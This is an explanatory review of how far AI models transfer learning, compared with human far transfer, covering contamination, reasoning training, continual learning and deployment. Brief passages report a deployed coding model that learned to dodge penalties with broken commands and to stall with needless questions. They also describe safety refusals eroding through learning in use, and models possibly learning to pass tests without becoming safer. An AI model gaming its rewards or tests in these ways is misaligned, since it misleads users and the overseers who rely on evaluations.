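After training on copies of some MuSR questions, the model improved by about 20 points even on MuSR questions it had seen no copies of, but it did not improve on a related test made from detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. A psychologist would call it near transfer without far transfer, and it looks a lot like the effect of memory training on people. Training on passages about similar topics did not improve MuSR scores, so the gain came from the copies.

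The evidence that the gains stop there is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories before the extra training, and guessing would have scored about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show any improvement. The related test for MBPP was easier, and reworded copies raised the score on it by almost 12 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that a question in MBPP has about four copies in every 10,000 training examples. When they added copies of MuSR questions at that rate to the training data of three models, those models scored 10 to 11 points higher on uncopied questions than models trained without copies. For Olmo 3, part of that gap appeared because the model without copies got worse. Four copies each of 125 questions took up 5% of the training set, so 20 such groups of questions would fill it. Ordinary training data could therefore contain that many copies for every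 test only if single passages served as copies of many questions.

Even so, copies can hide a complete lack of far transfer. If a share $c$ of the questions in a test have copies in the training data, then

$$\text{score} = c \, s_{\text{copy}} + (1 - c) \, s_{\text{new}}$$

where $s_{\text{copy}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the model's success rates on the two kinds of question. Suppose 76% of the questions have copies, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 10% of the others. It scores 71%. A psychologist who said that the model could do nothing far from its training would be nearly right about how it learns but badly wrong about its score.

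### Procedures that many documents share

To find out whether models do sums by looking up answers, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced answers back to pretraining documents. The direct method would be to delete a document, train the model again, and see whether it became less likely to give the same answer. Nobody could afford that for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with an influence function:

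$$I(x) = -\nabla f(w)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(x, w)$$

Here $x$ is a document, $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss on the document, $f$ is the log probability the model gives its answer, and $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A document gets a high score if training on it a little more would make the answer more likely. To check the method, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

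Ruis and colleagues then scored 5 million documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as a two-step sum or the slope of a line. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents.

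Documents that influenced the models' answer to one slope question tended to influence their answers to the others too. Many of the most influential documents showed how to calculate a slope, with a formula or computer code. The models had apparently learned a procedure from many documents and applied it to new numbers.

This is good evidence against simple lookup, at least for sums. But putting new numbers into a familiar formula is near transfer, and Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%. They didn't test whether learning about slopes helps with any other kind of problem. It might, since code was over-represented among the influential documents for every mathematical task. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports a more limited result from networks pretrained on sequences generated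 by simple programs. Particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills, so what carried over depended on the procedure.

### Rare versions of common tasks

A model with a fully general procedure should do equally well on common and rare versions of a task. For example, internet users often hide the ending of a film by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they hardly ever move letters 12 places, even though the two codes are equally complicated. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do worse on the 12-place code because they learn by predicting internet text. It also predicted that they would do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words. Both predictions were correct for models of the time.

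In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions, where earlier models had shown large gaps. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time.

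However, o1 still showed some of the difference. It wrote far more reasoning for the rare acronyms than for the common ones. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, it sorted them into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding messages ranged from 47% when the hidden sentence was improbable to 92% when it was probable.

These figures are more than two years old and are poor evidence of how well current models would do, but they help explain the gap between common and rare versions. That gap shrank in a model trained for reasoning as well as for predicting text, so it was partly a result of how developers had trained language models and not entirely a fixed limit of such models. People have a similar weakness, since most recite the alphabet much more slowly backwards than forwards.

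### Models with a known history

Another way to identify real extension is to control everything a model learns. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) trained small models of 100 million weights entirely on program-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem had a set number of steps and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so the researchers knew which lengths and settings were new to a model. They allowed 128 attempts at each problem and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

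In one experiment, pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't increase the number of these problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts, although the model solved more of them on its first attempt. But reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the model could already do, let it solve more problems of that length and also more of 15 to 20 steps, which it had almost always failed before. Models didn't make this gain when they practised on problems they could already solve or on ones that were much too hard.

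In a second experiment, the models' pretraining data included problems of up to 20 steps in one setting but only two-step problems in another. The models then practised problems in both settings with reinforcement learning. They learned to use their longer reasoning in the second setting, even on 20-step problems, if that setting had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or none.

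So training on very broad text might help far transfer as well as make it harder to measure, because a model trained on a little of every subject has something for later training to build on. But Zhang and colleagues pretrained on 10 billion tokens, so 1% of their data is about 100 million tokens, and few subjects make up as much as 1% of public text. A large model could be trained on 100 million tokens about a subject that makes up far less than 1% of its data, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the amount matters.

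In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) used another way to control what the learner had read. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931, when nobody had yet written a computer program in anything like a modern language. Then they showed it a few Python functions in the prompt and asked for new ones, giving it 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Models trained on the modern web did far better.

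The most interesting success was again a letter code. The prompt included a function that moved each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the function that undoes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copies an example and changes one character has a fair chance of finding the right change in 100 attempts. Results improve slowly as the models get bigger, so this weak ability may not be fixed.

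A model can also learn from a prompt without having seen any human text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a network trained only on artificial sequences. When it started on Wikipedia articles in an unfamiliar language, it could predict nothing and needed the full eight bits to encode each byte of text. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte in each of six languages, including English, Hindi and Korean. It also learned from examples in the prompt to identify the larger of two three-digit numbers. It was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, but only 68% when they were close.

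This is far transfer by almost any definition, since the network's training contained no languages. But predicting the next letter of an article is much easier than understanding the article. The artificial sequences were also designed to teach the network to find patterns in whatever came next, while chess lessons have no such purpose. The result shows that networks can acquire a general way of learning, but it doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary text has done so.

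### Models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare language models with individual learners. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that a large model is best understood as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They compare such models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. *AI as Social Technology*, which develops the idea, credits Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2024) with describing models as "cultural" technologies.

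Shalizi (2025) explains that ideas always pass from one mind to another through something outside both, such as speech or a diagram. Cultural technologies, such as sound recording, change how this happens. He concludes that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

If that is right, the chess trial does not apply to these models, because a model's range would reflect the range of human writing, however narrow each writer was. A model could also bring together things that no single person had read. For example, a historian of alchemy may not read the languages of all the surviving manuscripts. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) lists reasoning in many languages and searching across specialities among the strengths that make current models useful to historians.

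The experiment with old text supports part of this view. Levine and colleagues compared their model with one that had the same design and amount of training computation but learned from the modern web. The modern model did better on most tests, but its lead shrank by about half when they left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. Some of what a model can do therefore depends directly on what people had written by a certain date, although errors in the scanned books also hurt the performance of the model trained on old text.

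The view is harder to apply when a model produces something that nobody had written down.

### A proof that nobody had written

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of getting a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are:

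$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc \qquad\qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For a larger table, both use one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 20 rows has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes only several thousand steps, because the minus signs let much of the work cancel. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

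As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a table with $n$ rows takes at least

$$2^{\,c (\log n)^{4/3}}$$

additions and multiplications for large $n$, where $c$ is some positive constant. An efficient method would need at most $n^k$ for some fixed $k$, which is the same as $2^{\,k \log n}$. However large $k$ is, $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$, so no efficient method exists. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3, which leads to the same conclusion. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

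The training data could not have contained a near copy of such a proof, because mathematicians had been looking for one for more than 40 years. The models also did not follow the best-known human plan, a research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the programme had aimed at a closely related question and that neither proof uses it.

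Anthropic's proof builds on techniques that were already in the literature, though. It uses a variant of a tool invented by the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It deals with one case by diagonalisation, which means building something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used the method in the nineteenth century, and Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book".

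The proof is therefore a new combination of known methods, but so is much of the best human mathematics. 张 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, writes that Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the result goes far beyond earlier techniques. The two releases came about four hours apart, according to the same report, and Aaronson finds their techniques similar. Perhaps the literature pointed towards this approach more strongly than anyone had noticed. If so, the models' breadth of knowledge may have helped them find it.

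Other results also raise the question of where a model's idea came from. Aaronson describes a new method for a decades-old problem about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The three researchers who published it wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had checked and simplified the work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, asked whether some wider theory would make an OpenAI proof in his field look obvious, and said he had no idea. He invited experts who found the calculations familiar to get in touch. A method that looks original in one field may be routine in another, and a model trained on both could have transferred it.

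These results rule out the idea that models can only retrieve what people have written. They are less of a problem for Farrell and colleagues, whose comparisons include markets. A market can arrive at a price that none of the buyers or sellers knew beforehand, so a social technology can produce new information. But the comparison leaves out how much of the work the model did, which is unlike anything a library has done. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

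### What did training beyond text contribute?

Training a model to predict text rewards it for writing what people would probably write. A correct proof of an open conjecture is very improbable text, and models trained mainly on prediction used to do worst on such text. So some other part of the training probably made a large difference.

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for taking a model beyond what people have written, because it can reward a correct answer that no person has ever given. Zhang and colleagues found that it can extend a small model's abilities beyond what it learned in pretraining, provided the problems are only slightly too hard for it. They suggest repeating the process, since problems that were much too hard at first become suitable as the model improves. If that works for large models, many small gains could add up to abilities very different from anything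 in the original text.

A reliable way to check answers may be just as important. Breen thinks what matters most for AI research is whether someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. The proof checker Lean can reject thousands of faulty proofs, so a model can try many approaches and keep the ones that pass. No program can check an interpretation of the French Revolution in this way.

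Researchers can't tell from the proofs alone how much of the success came from text, practice or search. To measure each contribution, they would have to give the same problem to a copy of the model that had only been pretrained, with the same number of attempts and the same checker.

Models with a cut-off date could provide a test outside mathematics. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The main difficulty is keeping later text out. Their own model has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, presumably from documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cut-off suggest that later text got in.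 A model that seemed to discover general relativity would have to pass this kind of check first, and even then its success could be due to a single later textbook in the training data.

### When human failures still support a forecast

The human experiments support forecasts of the form "a learner trained on A will not be good at B". Such forecasts rarely apply to a model trained on most public text, because A then includes most well-known tasks. For example, chess lessons don't make children better at mathematics, but a language model has trained on both subjects, so we can't use this finding to predict whether it can do both, even if its far transfer is no better than a child's.

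The forecast is more reliable for tasks that people have written little about. Thousands of textbooks cover bookkeeping, but only two employees may know how their firm handles late suppliers. Epoch AI found that models did worse than its employees on its own work, which fits this pattern, although unwritten standards are only one possible reason. A forecaster should therefore ask how well documented a task is before asking how different it looks from other tasks.

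The content of the text has a more limited effect. People can fail to transfer a skill just because they don't think to use it. Text removes that obstacle when someone has already written down the comparison. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP required more than that, since they combine methods in a way nobody had recorded.

But a new result can be close to what a model was trained on. A model that proves a new theorem in algebra, for example, has almost certainly practised a great deal of algebra. The chess trial therefore gives no reason to expect models to fail at unsolved problems in mathematics, though it does give some reason to doubt that practice at proving theorems will, on its own, make a model better at dealing with late suppliers.

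## Does it matter that people keep learning while a deployed model's weights are frozen?

Like a newly deployed language model, a new employee doesn't know how the firm handles late suppliers. The employee learns some of this from colleagues and the rest from mistakes, and a year later can do it while thinking about something else. The model can read the same explanations, but developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so nothing that happens in the office changes them.

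### How people keep what they learn

Synapses, the connections between brain cells, grow stronger or weaker with experience throughout life. A brain that changed them quickly could learn a colleague's name from one meeting, but the change might damage older knowledge that depends on the same synapses. Slower changes would make the older knowledge safer, but learning the name could take hundreds of meetings.

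In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that people have two learning systems, one fast and one slow, an idea they called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns quickly. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, it stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap very little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite an old one. The cortex learns slowly, much as a neural network does in training. According to the theory, the hippocampus reactivates recent memories many times, partly during sleep, and the cortex learns a little from each repetition. Psychologists call this consolidation.

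Suppose a child who knows robins and sparrows sees a penguin at a zoo. If the child's cortex learned only from penguins for a week, it might lose the rule that birds usually fly. If the brain instead replays memories of the penguin among memories of robins and sparrows, the cortex can learn that penguins don't fly and still keep the rule.

### What a deployed model keeps

Recent experience does not change a deployed model's weights. The model can use only the information from a conversation that is in its prompt, which grows with each message. Some systems also save notes to a file and copy them into later prompts.

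In-context learning depends on attention, the part of a language model that lets the calculation at one word draw on earlier words. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, give this example of a prompt:

strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum → ?

In simplified form, the model completes it like this:

1. The model turns every word into a list of numbers, its activations.
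2. At the question mark, an attention head (one of many small attention calculations) gives each earlier word a score, $s_i$, for how relevant it is.
3. The head turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

4. It mixes information from the words in those proportions. If "red" and "yellow" each score 3 and "strawberry" and "banana" each score 1, each colour gets a share of 0.44 and each fruit 0.06. The mixture is therefore 88% colour words.
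5. Another head brings in "plum". Later layers combine "colour" with "plum", and the model gives a high probability to "purple".

A real model has many heads in dozens of layers, and researchers don't yet understand the calculation in detail. But even this simple version shows that the examples make it clear the task is to name a colour, while the fact that plums are purple comes from the weights.

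If the user adds that a dax is an invented fruit and that daxes are green, the model can also answer "green" for a dax. In a new conversation it can only guess the color, even after a thousand such conversations. With no examples before "plum →", the model might continue with "prune".

### Working memory and synapses

Like Karpathy, Russin and colleagues compare in-context learning to working memory. They compare in-weights learning to changes in synapses. They tested the comparison with a task in which each coloured animal has a place on a five-by-five grid. The colour might set the column and the animal the row, so a learner who knows where other blue animals and alligators go can work out where a blue alligator goes. The learner sees nine of the 25 combinations and has to place the other 16.

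A network that could learn only by changing its weights memorised the nine examples but failed on the rest. The researchers trained another network on 12,000 tasks of the same kind, then froze its weights and put nine examples of a new task in the prompt. That network placed nearly all the other animals correctly. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models, also did well from the prompt alone, without special training on such grids.

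The researchers then let the weights change while the network learned a new task, and randomly blocked its attention to some of the examples. With more blocking, the network made more mistakes at first. Mistakes raise the loss, so gradient descent changed the weights more, and the network did better in a later test with no examples in the prompt. Similarly, when people have more to hold in working memory as they learn, they learn more slowly but remember more later.

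This suggests that a deployed model differs from both. In the experiment, changes to the weights took over when in-context learning failed, but a deployed model has no such fallback. If it can't work out the firm's rules about suppliers from the prompt, its mistakes don't change its weights, and it may make the same mistakes in the next conversation.

The order of examples also mattered. When the networks learned by changing their weights, they did better with mixed examples than with one category at a time, because learning the second category overwrote what they had learned about the first. In-context learning worked better with one category at a time, as human learning does when a simple rule separates the categories. The match with people is partly a result of the training, since all the practice tasks presented one group of examples at a time. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better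 with grouped examples, and their training data consisted mostly of ordinary text.

### Lessons in files

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets out the difference between changing a model and changing its notes. In slightly simplified notation, a learning system has weights $w$ and stored notes $s$, and experience $e$ updates both:

$$(w, s) \rightarrow (w', s')$$

When the weights are frozen, only the notes change:

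$$(w, s) \rightarrow (w, s')$$

A note can last for years, but it affects an answer only if the system puts it into the prompt and the model uses it well.

To measure how much such memory helps, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system on a series of related problems twice, with and without its memory of earlier ones. In one series, it answered 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and halfway through the researchers changed some of the names. Their measure of gain is:

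$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average score and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible score. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of the series in its prompt, had a gain of 25.4%. The gain fell to 18.2% when the same model had to rely on notes it wrote for itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with notes. Notes lose information, and the model has to write them before it sees what later problems require. The full history can also outgrow the prompt, which holds a limited amount of text. Some systems also kept using wrong conclusions from early problems after feedback had contradicted them.

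In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured speed as well as final results. Five AI agents worked through series of small research tasks, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier tasks, and another started each task afresh. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the copies with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with memory, but the other four agents' final scores differed by less than one point with and without it.

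These results give little support to Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that earlier practice might speed up later improvement. Memory helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner, and that solution was often better. But after Qin and colleagues accounted for this head start, none of the agents improved faster with memory. Some of the head start may have come from reusing old code, which saves time without requiring any insight. Most of the comparisons are also based on a single run.

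An agent's notes can interfere with one another even though its weights never change. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* that an instruction learned from one kind of programming repair could make an agent worse at other kinds. When the agent looked up only instructions from the same kind of task, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. This interference is easier to fix than catastrophic forgetting because the old note is still stored.

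In the October results from *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, cleared only 47.7% of the levels in 120 professional tasks, even with a second try after feedback. The score is low partly because each task has five levels, and failing one counts as failing all the later ones. An agent that passed 75% of the levels it reached would clear about 46% of all levels and complete about 24% of the tasks, close to the 23.3% that Opus 5 completed. The score also doesn't separate learning from existing ability, since an agent that can already do a level passes it without learning anything.

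*When Memories Get Good* argues that prompts and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. That is plausible for a firm's rules about suppliers, which someone could write down in a few pages, but less so for skills that people can't fully put into words, such as judging which supplier's excuse to believe. The modest gains in these experiments aren't conclusive, since better models may write and use better notes.

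### Changing the weights after release

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, December 2025) reported that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use as a brain does. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems did not update their weights during use. The agents in the October and November experiments also had fixed weights.

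Developers have been optimistic about changing this. The publication Transformer reports that Dario Amodei said the problem might be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Whether Douglas was right depends partly on whether learning through notes counts as a solution.

The coding company Cursor comes closer than most to having a deployed model that keeps learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how Cursor trains its model, Composer, on what users do with the model's work. The company turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights, producing a new version about every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor tests each version for lost abilities before release. daily.dev reports that the training raised the rate at which users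 kept the model's edits by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

This still differs from how an employee learns. The weights change between versions, and each change draws on the combined behaviour of many users. Someone who corrects the model today may see no effect tomorrow, or may see the effect of other people's corrections.

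In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested updating a model from a single stream of experience. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The test used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The system saved recent conversations and trained the model on them repeatedly, somewhat like the way the hippocampus is thought to replay memories to the cortex. This training changed a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged.

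| Method | Success on groups not yet met | Average fall from best score on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, best method | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The model with changing weights learned more and forgot less. However, putting examples in the prompt did no better than no learning, so it was a weak baseline. The new scenarios were also of the same kind as the old ones, so this was near transfer. The forgetting score didn't cover unrelated abilities such as mathematics or translation.

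*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a model forgets less when it trains on its own recent attempts, as in most reinforcement learning, than when it trains on examples from elsewhere. Google researchers have built a model in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that this was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

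### What a transfer score measures

A lesson can therefore end up in very different places:

| Where the lesson is | What happens to it later | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's brain | Usually fades unless the person uses it | Not possible at will |
| A prompt | Gone in a new conversation | Start a new conversation |
| A saved file | Lasts, but helps only when it reaches a prompt | Delete the file |
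| A model's weights | Lasts until further training changes it | No reliable method for a single lesson |

Researchers who study transfer in people look for lasting change, so they give the final test without the training materials. In the English chess trial, the test came a year later. In a typical test of in-context learning, the examples stay in the model's context while it answers, which makes the test more like an open-book exam.

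Suppose a pupil and a model each see ten examples of an invented way to multiply, and both get 80% of new sums right. A week later, without the examples, the pupil might get 50% right. The model would score the same as before it saw them, because its weights had not changed. Someone who used the equal first scores to predict how the two would do after a month of work would be wrong about at least one of them.

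A fairer comparison with a human study would be to fine-tune the model and then test it without examples, as Liu and colleagues did with their games. Even this comparison isn't exact, because fine-tuned weights don't change while nobody is training them. A year's delay before testing would have made no difference to those models, but it may have erased whatever the chess pupils had gained.

None of this makes in-context learning less useful. If the firm can put its supplier rules into every prompt, it may not care whether the model retains them afterwards.

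### If models learned on the job

Some predictions that make sense for people don't apply to a model with frozen weights. An employee who handles only refunds for a year may get rusty at technical questions, but the same work can't have that effect on the model. If its weights changed with use, the research on interference would apply, and the order of its work might matter, as it did in Russin and colleagues' experiment. Copies in different firms would also become less alike, so testing one would tell us less about the others.

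Safety testing would change most if deployed models kept learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that testers now examine the same fixed model that users will meet. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software when testers ask. After release, users object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals with good reasons for their requests. If the assistant's training rewards satisfied users, it may gradually learn to comply, even though nobody attacked it. This can happen because the weights behind its refusals are not kept separate from the weights that change.

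Fallah and colleagues found that learning in use can also make a model harder to manipulate, since their training rewarded it for keeping to the rules. Whether a model becomes easier or harder to manipulate depends on what the training rewards. Either way, the test results from before release no longer apply to the model in use.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before testers examine it again, and logging what it learned. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can test every new version automatically, but it leaves outside experts little time to look for dangerous abilities. If constant testing becomes part of the model's experience, the model may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Wilf-Townsend adds that responsibility would be harder to assign. If an insurance agent's ordinary use taught a model to discriminate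 against customers, it isn't obvious whether the agent or the developer should be liable.

Some of these problems can arise even when the weights are frozen. An agent with six months of notes may behave differently from the same model with an empty memory, and a test of the empty version could miss the difference. Qin and colleagues warn that a mistaken assumption or a malicious instruction in saved files could affect many later tasks, though they didn't test such attacks. Testers can partly prepare for this by filling the memory with realistic notes before a test. If a note causes harm, someone who finds it can delete it, which nobody can yet reliably do with a single lesson in the weights.

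## Are human experts narrow because time is short or because the mind is specialised?

People go on learning throughout their careers, but most become expert in only one or two fields. A tax lawyer with thirty years' experience usually can't also design a bridge. This may be because the human mind is specialised, as Goldfeder and colleagues would say, or because the lawyer spent those thirty years on tax and had no time to learn engineering.

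If time is the limit, a lawyer with another thirty years could also become a good engineer, and people who learn faster or live longer should be able to master more fields. If the limit is that the brain is specialised, extra years would make little difference, because a brain suited to one field would be poorly suited to most others. The difference matters for AI because a network can get far more training than fits into a human life, so if people are narrow only for lack of time, that is no reason to expect networks to be narrow too.

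### Nine fields in a working life

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 45 years has

$$45 \times 2{,}000 = 90{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

Winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours of practice, according to *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019). At that rate, a working life has room for three fields, rather than the nine it would have if expertise took 10,000 hours. Malcolm Gladwell made the 10,000-hour rule famous in his book *Outliers*, citing research on violinists by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. Ericsson disowned the rule, writing with Harwell that there was no evidence for a magic number.

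Both sums assume that each new field takes as long as the last. Suppose instead that each field took 20% less time than the one before. However many fields a person learned, the total would stay below

$$10{,}000 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{10{,}000}{1 - 0.8} = 50{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

which is 25 years of work. Even with a saving of 10%, 90,000 hours would be enough for 21 fields. Real savings wouldn't keep compounding like this, but the sum shows that time is a tight limit only if expertise in one field saves little time in the next. Anyone who blames lack of time for human narrowness is therefore also assuming weak transfer, which is what most experiments on far transfer in people have found.

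Most people still don't manage three fields, let alone nine. One reason may be the time it takes to stay current. If each field takes 500 hours a year, four fill the working year. Another reason may be money. A surgeon who could also have been a decent architect will usually be better off performing more operations and hiring an architect. For this reason, people can end up narrow even if they have the time and ability to be broad.

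### More to learn in every generation

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators may have more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators can study longer or choose a narrower field. Either way, each can do less alone, so they rely more on teams.

If Jones is right, experts should become narrower over the centuries even though their brains stay much the same. The time explanation predicts this narrowing, but a fixed set of specialised abilities would not, on its own, make a modern physicist narrower than one in 1700.

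*Against the burden of knowledge* objects that new theories often replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. When astronomers replaced circular orbits with ellipses, they no longer needed the system of circles upon circles that their predecessors had spent years learning. This is good reason to doubt that the burden grows steadily in every field. But astronomers today, who can skip the circles, still have to learn relativity and the analysis of starlight, so replacement may only slow the growth.

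### How much a person can take in

A person also learns slowly within each hour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types two words a second with about five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

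Other tasks give similar figures. One record holder memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Some estimates are higher, such as 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, but all are far below the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses gather.

People keep even less. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and took a test minutes or days later. To allow for lucky guesses, he compared their scores with those of people who hadn't studied the material. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports that people retained about 2 bits per second of study, whatever the material.

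The table lists these rates beside an estimate from *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). Most of the estimated 12.5 million bits encode word meanings, and only about 700 encode grammar.

| What a person learns or could store | Bits |
|---|---|
| A first language, by age 18 | 12.5 million |
| 10,000 hours of practice at 2 bits a second | 72 million |
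| A lifetime at 2 bits a second | Somewhat over 1 billion |
| 100 years without sleep at 10 bits a second | About 30 billion |
| Upper limit for all the synapses in a brain | 500 trillion |

Nine fields of 10,000 hours each would take up about a millionth of the capacity in the last row. That row is a big overestimate, as Zheng and Meister admit, but it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds of thousands before storage became the limit. Landauer's lifetime figure is a rate multiplied by a lifespan, so it measures how much enters memory and doesn't show that memory fills up.

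The numbers fit the time explanation, but the low rate is itself a feature of the brain. Zheng and Meister point out that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. So the brain does limit breadth, but by making every field slow to learn rather than by being suited to some fields and not others. A network that processes thousands of passages in parallel doesn't share this limit.

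The estimates are also less reliable for physical skills. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10 bits include only what changes the outcome of the task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing to a typist's rate. Force matters when playing the piano, so a pianist's count would have to include it. Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle at all.

### Signs of specialised machinery

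Some learning depends on when it happens as well as how long it takes. A sensitive period is a stage of development when experience has an unusually strong effect on the brain. In one well-known experiment, researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. If expertise depended on periods like this, someone who started at 40 couldn't make up for it by practising more. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that the psychologist Brooke Macnamara and her colleagues suspected starting age might help explain who becomes expert.

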